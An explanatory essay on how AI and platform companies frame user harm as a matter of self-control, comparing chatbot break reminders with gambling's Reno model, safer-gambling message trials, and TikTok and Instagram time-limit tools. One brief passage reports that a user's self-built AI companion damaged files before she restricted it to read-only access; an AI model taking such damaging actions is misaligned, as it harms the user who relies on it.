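# Individual-responsibility framing in AI companies' user wellbeing policies

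## What it means to treat harm as a matter of self-control

Chatbots such as ChatGPT can continue a conversation for as long as the user wants, and the companies that make them now advise using them in moderation. Suppose someone starts chatting at nine in the evening and is still going at midnight. One version of the product shows a small window that suggests a break and closes with a tap. OpenAI has a roughly similar reminder in ChatGPT. Another version ends the session at midnight, or stops asking the affectionate questions that made it hard to leave. The reminder helps only users who read it and then put the phone down, while the second version also helps users who do nothing.

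A company that relies on a pop-up alone treats a long night of use as something for the user to manage. *Individual-responsibility framing* means presenting harm from a product as mainly a matter of the user's choices and self-control. It is much older than chatbots. The radio programme Science Friday, introducing an interview with the behavioural scientist Nick Chater, gave two familiar examples, "please drink responsibly" in alcohol adverts and "when the fun stops, stop" in gambling ones. In gambling, the idea grew into a doctrine called the Reno model, which has its own research literature. Advice fits this framing when it replaces other measures. A pop-up therefore doesn't prove that a company thinks this way, since the company may also have redesigned the product.

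People can use the framing to describe causes (she stayed up because she finds it hard to stop), assign blame (she should have stopped) and guide policy (so teach people to stop). The second doesn't follow from the first, nor the third from the second, though it is easy to reason as if they did.

Self-control is often part of the explanation for harm, since people differ in how much they have and the same app can affect two people very differently. But a difference between users can't explain a change that happens to nearly all of them. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) makes this point about obesity. It reports no evidence that people's preference for pleasure now over health later has shifted in a way that would account for differences in obesity between periods or places, whereas people who migrate often take on the obesity pattern of their new home. Self-control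 may well explain which people in a town gain weight while explaining very little of a weight gain across the whole town.

People are to blame for a harm only if they caused it and had a fair chance to act otherwise. Chater and Loewenstein worry that talk of individual weakness leads people to blame themselves for failures they had little chance of avoiding. *Self-Care and Mental Health* (2026), a review of more than a decade of research on self-care technology, describes a similar double burden, in which users can bear both the risk of harm from a poorly suited tool and the blame for failing to manage their own care.

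Weak self-control could be a reason to give people advice, but it could equally be a reason for firmer rules. Chater and Loewenstein point out in *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), their answer to critics, that most societies reason the second way about children and alcohol.

Gambling laws can recognise that a product causes some of the harm and still leave much of the responsibility for preventing it to the gambler. Ukhova, Marionneau and colleagues (2024), in *Public health approaches to gambling*, read the laws of 25 jurisdictions that had recently legalised or banned some form of gambling, and recorded separately what each law treated as the problem, the cause and the remedy. Ten of the laws named the design of gambling products as a cause of harm, but only six restricted that design. Eighteen provided for self-exclusion, which lets gamblers ban themselves from gambling.

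### Changing the players or changing the rules

Chater and Loewenstein describe this with the terms *i-frame* and *s-frame*, which Ukhova's team and others have adopted. An i-frame measure tries to change what individuals do within the existing rules, while an s-frame measure changes the rules of the system in which they act. A household energy bill with a chart of the neighbours' consumption is an i-frame measure against climate change, and a carbon tax is an s-frame one. For obesity, the corresponding pair would be calorie labels and a sugar tax.

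Both men spent years designing i-frame measures, and part of their complaint is that these measures do little. They cite an analysis of every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test small changes in how choices are presented. Across 126 randomised trials and 23 million people, the average effect was 1.4%. The average for trials published in academic journals, which favour striking results, was 8.7%.

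Their more contentious claim is that i-frame measures crowd out s-frame ones. Part of the argument is psychological. Seeing a problem in one way makes it harder to see it in others, and people tend to treat responsibility as a fixed sum, so the more they assign to the individual, the less they assign to the system. Doing something, however small, also relieves worry. The direct evidence comes from experiments. People who merely learned about a green-energy nudge became less willing to back a carbon tax, and so did Japanese households randomly assigned to report their own energy-saving efforts. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues attribute this to competition between the two kinds of measure for the limited attention of the public and policymakers, even though the measures are compatible in principle.

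On this account, the effect is obviously useful to companies. The oil company BP promoted a personal carbon footprint calculator, which nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004. Chater and Loewenstein see a pattern of corporations promoting personal restraint in public while lobbying against new rules, and they have since argued this in a book, *It's on You* (2026).

The main published reply came from Cass Sunstein, a former US government official who co-wrote *Nudge*. Sunstein (2023), in *Conspiracy Theory*, calls the complaint baseless, arguing that behavioural science in government mostly serves to reform systems and that no evidence shows individual measures make such reform less likely. In the body of the reply, *The real world of policymaking*, he says he has worked on well over 2,000 regulations and knows of no case in which an i-frame measure stopped an s-frame one. He finds the reverse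 more plausible, because a label or a warning can alert officials to a problem. In his view, surveys in which support for a tax drops after people hear of a nudge prove nothing about how laws get made. He also doubts that anyone could argue that the United States has no carbon tax because of BP's interest in carbon footprints.

That last question is a good one, but it challenges a stronger claim than the one being made. Chater and Loewenstein answered that they had never ranked crowding out among the chief causes of political inaction, and that other senior policymakers had described cases of it to them. They also conceded that the two kinds of measure can and should work together, and that in one of the carbon tax experiments the effect disappeared once people learned how little the nudge would achieve.

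A more recent study supports Sunstein. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, gave people in Iran and Australia lists of climate measures to rate. In the first experiment, some participants saw a list in which eight of the ten measures were individual. In the second, with more than 600 Australian adults, some saw only individual measures. Neither list reduced support for systemic policies. Ghasemi and colleagues also list earlier studies on both sides.

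Crowding out probably happens sometimes, especially when people overestimate how well the small measure works. These experiments concern climate, pensions and health, so they can't show that a break reminder weakens support for regulating chatbots. But they suggest it could if the public or legislators believe the reminder works better than it does.

### A ladder of measures

"Individual" and "systemic" are coarse labels for the measures a chatbot company or a government might take. It helps to arrange these measures by how much the user has to do. A *default* is the setting that applies unless someone changes it, so an opt-in tool is off by default and an opt-out tool is on.

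| Measure | Example | Who must act | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | A break reminder that the user can dismiss | The user, every time it appears | The session continues |
| Opt-in tool | A daily time limit in the settings menu | The user or a parent, in advance | The limit stays off |
| Default that can be switched off | The same limit, on from the first day | The company sets it; the user acts only to remove it | The limit applies |
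| Hard limit | A session that ends after a fixed time, with no setting to prevent it | The company | Without the company's work there is no limit; once it exists, it applies to every user |
| Ban on a feature | No romantic role-play in children's accounts | A regulator or legislature, or the company by its own choice; the company must then remove the feature | The feature stays |
| Liability | A court orders the company to pay for harm | The injured person or the family, by suing | The company pays nothing |

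Break reminders and optional time limits are *user-side tools*, which work only if the user or a parent acts on them. A *product-level obligation* is a company's duty to change, test or limit the product itself, whatever the user does. Hard limits and bans become product-level obligations when the law requires them.

The biggest step is probably from opt-in to opt-out, because people tend to leave settings alone. Chater and Loewenstein describe a Swiss field trial in which energy suppliers placed customers on a more expensive green tariff that they were free to leave. Over 85% of individuals and 75% of businesses stayed for years. Defaults also blur the line between the i-frame and the s-frame. If people don't notice that a setting exists, changing the default amounts to imposing a rule on them while appearing to leave them a choice. By contrast, a time limit that users can dismiss with one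 tap barely differs from a message.

Gambling legislators have mostly chosen less restrictive measures. Ukhova and colleagues found voluntary limits in 13 of the 25 jurisdictions they studied and mandatory limits in three. A measure's name can also be misleading. A *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, sounds like a demand on the company. The Dutch law on remote gambling imposes one, but it is a duty to help players "in taking their own responsibility".

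A law that requires a message can also leave the user responsible for acting on it. Chater and Loewenstein discuss bans on cigarette displays in shops, which change the rules for retailers but only nudge smokers, who can still buy cigarettes. Similarly, if a law forced every chatbot to show a break reminder, the company would have to comply, but it would still be up to the user to stop.

A control also takes more effort from the user when nothing enforces it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) looks at people who build or modify their own AI companions and so make decisions that a company would otherwise make for them. One participant relied on an informal agreement that the companion would consult her owner before acting, which worked only as long as the software complied. Another set an enforced limit by restricting the software to reading files, but only after it had damaged some. When corrections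 didn't last, the main control people had left was to use the companion less.

Even so, not every measure should be as restrictive as possible. A hard limit on session length that ends a lonely user's three-hour conversation would also cut off a student two pages from the end of an essay, and many adults would rather decide for themselves when to stop.

### Four questions about who carries the responsibility

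Asking users to show some restraint is often perfectly fair. The following four questions are this reference's own test, with no standing outside it, for judging when a company has shifted responsibility onto users unfairly:

1. Who controls the feature?
2. Who knows the risk?
3. Who gains from use?
4. Who bears the cost when self-control fails?

Treating harm as a matter of self-control makes sense for a kitchen knife. The cook controls the knife, knows it cuts, benefits from using it and is the one hurt if it slips. The manufacturer earns nothing extra from another hour of chopping, so a warning to "mind your fingers" doesn't seem evasive. The framing becomes a problem when one party has the control, the knowledge and the benefit, while someone else suffers the harm.

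Because users can type anything to a chatbot, they can seem to have more control than they do. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, call this an illusion of high user agency. The provider's design choices shape the responses, and a user who wants to contest one has to do extra work. Their argument is about information, but it also applies to a chatbot's warmth or its habit of ending each reply with a question. Although a user can ask for less of either, the company sets the defaults for everyone.

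An AI company can compare usage across millions of people, while each user sees only their own. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) notes that AI companies hold the usage records needed to find out which features feed addiction and which relieve it. The article holds users partly responsible for controlling their own behaviour, but adds that appeals to moderation have proved insufficient with other addictions. A company that says it has not studied the matter and knows no more than its customers has a weak defence, since no one else is able to study it.

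The question of gain depends on how companies count use. *Engagement metrics*, such as session length, number of messages and number of daily users, measure how much people use a product. *Retention* is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. If 1,000 people try a chatbot on Monday and 400 open it again on Tuesday, its one-day retention is 40%.

High engagement is not bad in itself, since people return to useful things, but the metrics don't show whether the time was well spent. Someone who gets a clear answer in twenty seconds and leaves will lower the average session length, while someone who can't stop at midnight will raise it. A break reminder that worked would also lower it, so a company that judges itself by session length has a reason to prefer a reminder that people ignore. The conflict is milder if the company judges itself by retention, because a rested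 user may well come back. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which proposes that chatbots should owe their users the kind of loyalty a trustee owes, accepts that short-term returns favour maximising engagement. It recommends keeping engagement as a goal but ranking it below the user's best interests.

A failure of self-control first harms the user, through lost sleep, lost money or neglected friends, and then the people around them. The cook was harmed too, so this answer proves little by itself. It counts against a company that has already done badly on the other three questions, because such a company can keep profiting from a feature while other people bear the harm. A successful lawsuit makes the company pay for part of that harm, and liability is the only measure in the table that does so directly.

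## Responsible gambling: the doctrine and the trials of its messages

"When the fun stops, stop" is a short version of a doctrine that the gambling industry calls responsible gambling. Its most influential statement is the Reno model, which the researchers Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer published in 2004 as a guide for governments, gambling companies, health services and gamblers. The model's premise is that the final decision to gamble rests with the individual. To decide sensibly, people need to know how the games work and what they can lose. Companies therefore owe their customers accurate information and must not knowingly exploit vulnerable people, while governments make and enforce consumer protection laws.

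Most of this is hard to object to, but the assumptions around it are a problem. *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)* (Hancock and Smith, 2017) sets them out at length. They include the claims that gambling harms only a small number of players, that its social benefits exceed its social costs, that safety measures shouldn't spoil other players' enjoyment, and that companies, governments and health services have similar goals. A casino that accepted all this would have little reason to change its machines. It would put up posters, train its staff and help the few customers who got into trouble.

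In *Extending the RENO Model* (2015), Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues, who developed the model, trace the doctrine to the "responsible drinking" programmes that American distillers began soon after Prohibition. They acknowledge that the gambling versions emerged partly to deflect government regulation, but still regard both as genuine public health efforts. That position is coherent, since a measure can protect people whatever the motives of the company paying for it. Because of those motives, though, someone other than the company should check whether the measure works.

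### The dispute over the Reno model

Hancock and Smith argue that four papers by the model's developers, published over eleven years, repeatedly placed the burden on the gambler. The 2008 paper attributed spending more than intended to poor decisions or poor information. The 2011 paper said that, once informed, "gamblers assume the burden of gambling responsibly". Hancock and Smith agree that gamblers are responsible for their actions, but they argue that information can't do what the model relies on it to do. For example, they cite earlier work on gambling machines, which argued that players can enter a "zone" in which they no longer control their gambling. If so, a leaflet read before playing would do little to help them stop.

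Hancock and Smith also complain that the doctrine displaces regulation of gambling companies. In 2010 Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, proposed limiting machine bets to A$1 per button press and losses to A$150 an hour, but neither limit came into force. Hancock and Smith would rather give gambling companies a duty of care, with independent regulators and independent research. They report that some of the model's authors have testified as experts in lawsuits accusing gambling companies of breaching such a duty by letting addicted customers lose enormous sums. They also list the authors' industry funding. The addiction research division where Shaffer works received about seven million dollars from the gambling industry between 1996 and 2009. This funding is a reason to read the authors' work carefully, but it doesn't show that their conclusions are wrong.

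Shaffer, Ladouceur and Blaszczynski replied in 2017 that their critics had misread them, and repeated the point in *Gambling Control and Public Health* (2020) in response to a similar complaint in *The Lancet*. They noted that the 2004 paper had assigned responsibility to gamblers, companies, health services, community groups and governments, with government holding final responsibility for consumer protection law. They argued that the individual makes the decision to gamble, but that making this decision differs from being responsible for everything that follows. They also accepted that good information is necessary but not sufficient for an informed choice.

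They also argue that if gambling were addictive in itself, many or most gamblers would become addicted. They say only about 0.6% of the American population has a gambling disorder, and that this share has stayed roughly level since the 1970s while legal gambling expanded enormously. The low rate is weak evidence, because a product can be dangerous without harming most of the people who use it, as a steep staircase is. The stable rate would be a serious problem for the critics if the figures held up.

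Abbott (2020), in a reply also titled *Gambling Control and Public Health*, rejected some of the statements about the prevalence of problem gambling as poorly grounded in fact. He agreed that the model isn't confined to individuals, but according to multiple reviews, the responsible gambling measures most studied by researchers and most used by companies do focus on individuals and don't work very well. He calls these measures "RG-light" and would keep the heavier ones as part of a wider system of regulation. Delfabbro and King, in *Blame It on Reno*, likewise found that efforts to make high-risk products safer had mostly tried to modify the gambler's behaviour rather than the products.

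The Reno model does assign duties to five different parties, but its critics are right about how it was put into practice. Such a doctrine can still be reduced to a sticker in a betting-shop window if the sticker is the cheapest duty to fulfil.

### Testing the slogans

If informed choice protects people, a well-placed reminder should change what they do. From 2014 to 2021, British gambling companies displayed one such reminder, "when the fun stops, stop", in most betting-shop windows, on their websites and in their adverts. In *No credible evidence that UK safer gambling messages reduce gambling* (2020), Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues tested the slogan in three randomised experiments, which *The Lancet Public Health* published in 2022.

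In the first trial, 500 people could each place nine ten-pence bets on the FA Cup final at a bookmaker's odds or keep the money. The group shown the slogan took up 41.3% of the bets, slightly more than the 37.8% in the group that didn't see it. The industry objected that the researchers had left out the logos that usually accompany the slogan, that the stakes were too small and that nobody was risking their own money.

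These complaints were reasonable, and the team ran two larger experiments to address them. It used current versions of the message from the industry's website and gave participants a £3 bonus from an earlier task, which they could keep or gamble. In one experiment, 1,500 people played an online roulette game, and in the other, 1,000 people used a football betting site. The slogan didn't reduce gambling in either. The only statistically credible effect in the whole series was that people in the roulette game bet a larger share of their money after seeing the slogan.

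In October 2021 most of the industry switched to the message "take time to think". Newall, Hayes and colleagues tested it in *Evaluation of the "take time to think" safer gambling message*. They recruited British online gamblers, 2,278 of whom earned £5 by typing out scrambled letters. These participants could then keep the money or play roulette with it. One group saw no message, a second saw the message on screen throughout, and a third saw it throughout and also had to close a pop-up with the same words before playing.

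The message's advice is to slow down, so the researchers measured the time between spins. Players who had closed the pop-up took about half a second longer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Both message groups bet about two percentage points less of their money than the control group, a difference also within the range of chance. The number of spins barely differed, and in every group fewer than 3% clicked through to a gambling support service. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points or more in the share of money bet, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit. But a real two-point effect would reduce betting by only about ten pence on a typical £5 stake.

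The slogans may have been badly written. Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025) tried better ones in *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*, a study for the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy. They randomly assigned 4,532 adults who had gambled in the previous year to see a mock gambling site with no message or one of three. The first was a real company's message about available support. The second used a rollercoaster comparison to present safety tools as something for everybody, and the third added a prompt to reflect on one's own gambling. Afterwards, participants rated how likely they were to take steps in the next three months, such as setting a spending limit.

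This trial did find an effect, with the average likelihood of taking a protective step rising from 21.1% without a message to 24.5% with the rollercoaster messages. It couldn't show that the new messages worked better than the company's own. The gain came mainly from participants with no sign of a gambling problem, whose intentions rose from 13.4% to 20.6% with the second message and 18.5% with the third. Among those at some risk, intentions were already at 32.7% and no message changed them significantly.

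Results on the mock site were also mixed. People who saw a message were more likely to leave without choosing a game, but those who chose one, 86% of the total, staked about as much as they would have without a message. Only between 41.5% and 54.5% of those who saw a message could remember it, even though half of the participants finished the whole survey in under four minutes. One person who saw a message complained that it "looks like a cookie bar rather than anything worth reading".

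In the newest experiment, *Positive Emotional Harm Prevention (Safer) Gambling Messages*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2026) looked for wording that gamblers might find more persuasive. They asked 4,204 British gamblers to rate ten messages about the benefits of not gambling. The best message, which said that quitting could help the relationships that mattered most to them, scored 4.44 on a seven-point scale for whether it made them want to gamble less, slightly above the neutral score of 4. People with more severe gambling problems responded more favourably, the reverse of the pattern in the Behavioural Insights Team's trial. The experiment had no control group and did not measure gambling, so it only identifies messages worth testing. The researchers also cite an earlier test of nine such messages, which had no significant effect on self-reported spending over eight weeks.

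### Who designs the warning

A gambling company can undermine a warning without breaking any rule. In *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels*, Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022) looked at how British online operators displayed the warnings about odds that the rules required. Most used a confusing format, small type or an obscure help page. Behavioural scientists call this *sludge*, a design that makes a good decision harder.

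Even a prominent warning can also advertise the company. In *Not always as advertised*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues showed 2,741 British gamblers one 30-second television advert each and measured their urge to gamble before and after. Some saw operators' "safer gambling" adverts, which mostly promote tools such as deposit limits and use the company's normal colours and branding. Others saw ordinary betting offers, one of two campaigns by the charity GambleAware, or adverts for products such as instant coffee. The table gives average urge scores, on a scale from 0 to 36, for viewers who reported any urge.

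| Advert | Urge before | Urge after |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated product | 7.01 | 5.83 |
| Operator's betting offer | 7.26 | 9.36 |
| Operator's "safer gambling" advert | 7.16 | 7.16 |
| Charity's comic "bet regret" advert | 7.18 | 5.52 |
| Charity's first-person stories of gambling harm | 6.68 | 4.57 |

Gambling urges fell without any safety message when people watched a coffee advert, but stayed level when they watched a betting company recommend safer gambling, so on this measure the operators' safety adverts did worse than no safety advert. The charity's first-person stories, which people who had experienced gambling harm helped to create, did better than the coffee advert. Its comic campaign did no better, so keeping the industry out of the design isn't enough to make a safety advert effective. Urges don't always lead to bets, and the operators' adverts might still teach people about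 tools that they later use.

### What a short experiment can miss

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single online sessions, and several of the trials share the same core team. A slogan might work through repetition, as advertising is supposed to, or in combination with television campaigns. It might influence people days later but not in the minutes after they read it. It might also have had its full effect before the experiment began, because British gamblers had already seen it many times. Newall, Hayes and colleagues acknowledge each of these possibilities, and add that betting a bonus feels different from betting one's own money. Repetition could equally make a slogan less effective, since people stop noticing messages they see often.

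The Behavioural Insights Team's trial has a different weakness. Its participants staked imaginary money, and its main result measures what they intended to do, which Bokobza and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what people would actually do. The mock site also lacked the promotions that compete for attention on a real one.

*Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* covered 1.6 million sessions by about 70,000 people gambling their own money on an online slot-machine site. Among highly involved gamblers, 0.67% stopped at once after a simple pop-up, and 1.39% after an enhanced one that included information about other players and corrected common false beliefs. The comparison wasn't a true experiment, because different people saw the two versions, but the sudden spike in departures makes it fairly clear that the pop-up caused them. Better wording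 roughly doubled the effect, but about 986 of every 1,000 players still carried on.

Responsible gambling messages probably work on only a few people, and they work better when they contain something specific. A company with millions of customers could reasonably consider those few worth the trouble, but it would be wrong to treat the message as protection for the many customers it doesn't affect.

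### Limits that gamblers set for themselves

A deposit limit lets customers cap how much money they can pay into a gambling account over a given period. Whether a prompt gets more people to set a limit is easily confused with whether the people who set one then gamble less.

Messages seem to make people modestly more willing to set gambling limits. In the trial by Bokobza and colleagues, 37.2% of people who saw no message said they were likely to set a deposit or spending limit, against about 42% of those who saw either rollercoaster message. Fewer said they were likely to set a time limit, 26.2% without a message and around 30% with one. The trial measured intentions, but field studies with real gambling companies have also found that messages can increase the use of deposit limits. However, Newall and colleagues, in their study of adverts, describe the use of safer gambling tools as relatively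 rare.

In their review of the field studies, Newall, Hayes and colleagues note that messages have often had little or no effect on gambling itself. They cite two studies, one by the Behavioural Insights Team in 2018 and one by Heirene and Gainsbury in 2021, both for this finding and for the finding that messages can get customers to use the tool. It appears that a company can increase use of the tool while customers' gambling stays much the same.

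One reason might be that the limits are too high. Shaffer and colleagues, who are not hostile to such tools, warn that gamblers who must set a maximum loss in advance may choose a very high one and then play up to it. A £5,000 monthly limit does nothing for someone who normally loses £300 a month, and could even make a £1,000 loss seem restrained.

Comparing people who set limits with people who don't won't show whether limits reduce gambling, because someone who volunteers for a limit has often already decided to cut down and would probably have gambled less without it. To isolate the effect of the limit, researchers would have to assign limits at random, or randomly assign a prompt to set one and then follow the spending of everyone who received it, including those who ignored it. A company that reports only how many customers have switched on a limit hasn't shown whether the limit changed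 how much they gamble.

### From advice to self-blame

Advice that doesn't work could still do harm by adding to the self-blame that worries Chater and Loewenstein. Rintoul (2022), in *Can slogans prevent gambling harm?*, reports that critics such as the organisation Gambling with Lives object to the slogan "when the fun stops, stop" because it presents gambling as fun and makes the individual responsible for keeping it that way. The slogan implies that someone who kept gambling long after it stopped being fun has failed both to keep it fun and to stop.

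Shaffer, Ladouceur and Blaszczynski cite a 2019 survey in New South Wales in which most people who reported some gambling harm believed that they were personally responsible for it and were the main agent of their own recovery. They take this as support for their view that gamblers are agents who make decisions. A critic could take the same answers as evidence that gamblers have absorbed the industry's framing. The survey results fit both readings, and both could be true of the same person.

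In the British trial by Bokobza and colleagues, 72.6% of participants agreed that gambling harm can happen to anyone. Yet over half also agreed that people who experience it are responsible for their situation, and over half said they would feel ashamed if it happened to them. Shame can keep people from asking for help, and about four in ten of those most in need of support don't seek any. An earlier audit by the same organisation found that gambling companies often place responsibility solely on the individual in their messages, without mentioning their own duties.

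In the 2026 experiment by Newall and colleagues, the researchers wrote or chose messages to make people feel hopeful. Participants' written comments were still almost twice as likely to be negative as positive, and some participants found the tone judgmental or guilt-inducing. The lowest-ranked of the ten messages was "You're not you when you're gambling: Find the real you again."

It is much less certain that messages cause self-blame. In the Behavioural Insights Team's trial, people's views about responsibility and shame were the same whichever message they saw, and the same if they saw none. A few minutes with a banner evidently doesn't change these feelings, but the trial did not test the effect of seeing a slogan every day for seven years. Bad feelings are also not always harmful. When the 2026 team considered asking whether messages made people feel bad, someone who had experienced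 gambling harm pointed out that a moment of feeling bad could lead a person to seek help, so the team dropped the question.

### Changing the game

Roulette experiments allow an unusually direct comparison between advising players and changing the product, because much of the same team tested both on similar games. Before the "take time to think" trial, Newall, Hayes and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,002 people in which some players had to wait at least 60 seconds between spins. They report that the wait reduced the share of money bet by about 4.6 percentage points, and that those who gambled made 1.6 fewer spins on average. Both effects were statistically credible, while the message asking people to take their time had no credible effect on either measure.

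This result shows that an experiment of this kind can detect a change in gambling, so the method alone doesn't explain why the slogans failed. It also suggests that slowing the game does more than asking the player to slow down. The comparison is slightly weaker than it looks, because the two results come from separate experiments and the message trial couldn't rule out an effect of two points or somewhat more. A full minute between spins is also a drastic change that many recreational players would hate.

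British rules on gambling products have moved in the same direction, more gently. In 2019, after a long argument over the figure, the government cut the maximum stake on the roulette-style machines in betting shops from £100 to £2. Hancock and Smith describe a study that compared maximum stakes of £10 and £50 at a time when campaigners were asking for £2. A trade association for other gambling machines paid for it, and one of the study's authors also co-wrote a later Reno paper.

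The next restrictions applied to online slot machines. In October 2021, the month the industry launched "take time to think", the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, began requiring every spin to last at least 2.5 seconds. It also banned autoplay, which keeps the game spinning without the player pressing anything. In 2025 the government capped stakes on online slots at £5 a spin, and at £2 for players aged 18 to 24.

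These rules apply whatever the player does, but they can be as weak as a slogan if the regulator sets limits that few players will ever notice. At 2.5 seconds a spin, a player can still make 1,440 spins in an hour and stake £7,200 at £5 each, although much of that returns as winnings. The roulette experiment can't show what the British speed limit achieves, because it tested a wait 24 times as long on a different game.

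## Social media time limits: what company records showed

Researchers testing gambling messages mostly had to build mock gambling sites and recruit volunteers, whereas a social media company can turn on a reminder for some of its real users and measure how much time they spend on the platform. The company has little reason to publish a disappointing result, but American states have sued several of these companies, and some of the figures have become public in court papers and testimony. The records cover two tools that closely resemble a chatbot's break reminder.

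### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In October 2024, after an investigation lasting more than two years, 14 state attorneys general sued TikTok over harm to young users. They blacked out TikTok's internal material in their complaints, but Kentucky's lawyers did this badly, and Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages by copying and pasting the hidden text. A judge then sealed the complaint, but Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) had already read the passages and described them in *States probed TikTok for years*.

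TikTok let parents limit a child's use to between 40 minutes and two hours a day. It also created a tool, on by default, that showed a prompt after 60 minutes. When TikTok tested the tool, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of about 1.4%. The average was still about 47 minutes above the 60-minute mark.

A small average reduction can hide a large effect on a few people. If 3% of teenagers had cut their use by 50 minutes and the other 97% had ignored the prompt, the average would also have fallen by 1.5 minutes. Even then, the prompt would have failed to reduce most teenagers' use, and according to Kentucky's complaint, TikTok did not return to the problem.

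TikTok appears to have wanted the time-limit tool to improve its reputation and retain users. In an internal document, it measured the tool's success by "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention. By those standards, a prompt that earned good coverage was a success even if it barely changed use. An executive similarly described TikTok's "break" videos, which urge people to stop scrolling, as a useful talking point with policymakers but not altogether effective.

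One document stated that minors lack the executive function to control their screen time, while young adults have it. Executive function is the mental capacity to plan and resist impulses, and a prompt that teenagers can ignore depends on that capacity to work.

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He pointed to safety features that TikTok had launched voluntarily, including default screen-time limits. Kentucky's lawyers did choose the excerpts to win a case, and one employee's chat message isn't company policy. Context would matter less for the 1.5-minute figure, although it would help to know how many teenagers took part in the test and for how long. A disappointing test isn't an offence in itself, since sensible ideas often fail when tried. The stronger complaint is that TikTok kept promoting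 the tool as a safeguard after learning how little it did.

### Take a Break and its denominators

In 2021, Meta's Instagram introduced Take a Break, an opt-in reminder that suggested a ten-minute pause once a session passed a set length. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that year that early results were promising and that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on.

In August 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard a lawsuit by four states accusing Meta of misleading the public about its products and breaking a federal law on children's data. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023, testified that one of his first tasks was to count how many teenagers used Take Break. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* gives his figures, and Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam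 Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) gives a higher one from an internal document that the states' lawyers showed in court.

| Figure | Share of whom | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | Teenagers who had set the reminder | Kept it on |
| 1.8% | Teenagers on Instagram | Used the feature, at one point in time |
| About 0.2% | Teenagers who used Instagram in a given week | Took up the features against excessive use |
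| Less than 0.165% | Teenagers on Instagram | Switched the reminder on and then took the break |

All four can be true. If the 1.8% counts everyone who ever set the reminder, then out of 100,000 teenagers, 1,800 set it, more than 1,620 kept it on, and fewer than 165 took a break. That assumption may be wrong, because the internal figures might come from different months or count slightly different things. But even by the highest internal figure, 98,200 of the 100,000 never used the tool, and Mosseri's percentage excluded all of them.

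The teenagers counted in his figure had already chosen to limit their use, like gamblers who volunteer for a deposit limit, so it is unsurprising that most of them kept the reminder.

Volichenko testified that somebody had proposed turning the reminder on by default for everyone, and that Instagram had rejected the idea because the trade-off in "core metrics", which measure engagement, was not desirable. He described a lot of fear that an opt-out safety feature would cause large declines in them, which several levels of leadership would have to explain to their superiors.

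This fear suggests that managers expected the reminder to have an effect if they switched it on. They may have overestimated that effect. TikTok's prompt was on by default and reduced teenagers' time by only 1.4%, though at a company of that size a manager might well have to account for a 1.4% loss. Either way, by Volichenko's account, Instagram chose engagement over the tool after weighing the two.

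Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified before Volichenko, said that Take a Break was "designed to fail". Most people never change such a setting, and those who turned the feature on could snooze the reminder. He compared it to a car airbag that the driver has to switch on before every trip.

### What a session reminder can't see

Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, drew out another reason for the low numbers. Take a Break measured the length of a single session, so it would never reach someone who opened the app briefly many times a day, even if that person had a serious problem.

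If the reminder appears after 20 minutes of continuous use, a girl who opens Instagram 60 times a day for three minutes each time will spend three hours on it without seeing the reminder. Her brother, who watches videos there only for 25 minutes after dinner, will see it every evening. Stekloff was right that the tool didn't suit everyone, but Instagram chose to count the length of each session. A reminder based on total daily minutes would have reached the girl. A chatbot reminder that measures only the length of a conversation would also miss people who have many short ones.

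### Meta's defence

Stekloff also said that two in every 1,000 was still hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. When Stekloff asked whether the company's communication had been a sham, Volichenko answered, "No, it was accurate." He said that his team had reached its goal, but that he had not thought the goal ambitious enough.

He also testified that when he raised the low figures, he was told not to worry, because part of the team's purpose was to protect Meta from the lawsuits it expected. He said his manager told him to announce the findings as improvements to the tool. This is one former employee's account under oath, and the trial ended before the court could rule on any of it.

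Mosseri told the court that the pop-ups had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that he wished Instagram had fixed the tool sooner. He confirmed that parents at the time could not have known that only one or two in a hundred teenagers would use it, and that Meta had never disclosed the figure. His main defence was that Take a Break was a small part of a much wider set of tools. He said "there are no silver bullets to problems like this" and that the company had to do many things that add up.

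Offering many tools is a sensible way to approach a hard problem, provided that their effects add up. Ten tools that each reach a different 0.2% of teenagers would together reach 2%. To judge the whole set, an outsider would need to know how many teenagers use each tool and what effect it has, and Meta had not published how many used this one.

The strongest point in Meta's favor is that it later turned Take a Break on by default for teenagers. It did this in late 2024 by introducing special teen accounts, and users under 16 need a parent's consent to turn the feature off. Mosseri said this made the early take-up "entirely moot". Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, pointed out that the states had sued Meta in 2023, before the change.

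Meta said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions, so the new default has evidently solved the problem of take-up. Its effect on overuse is less clear, because many of those teenagers may dismiss the reminder every time. Volichenko's lowest figure was for teenagers who took the break, and Meta gave no comparable figure for the new accounts.

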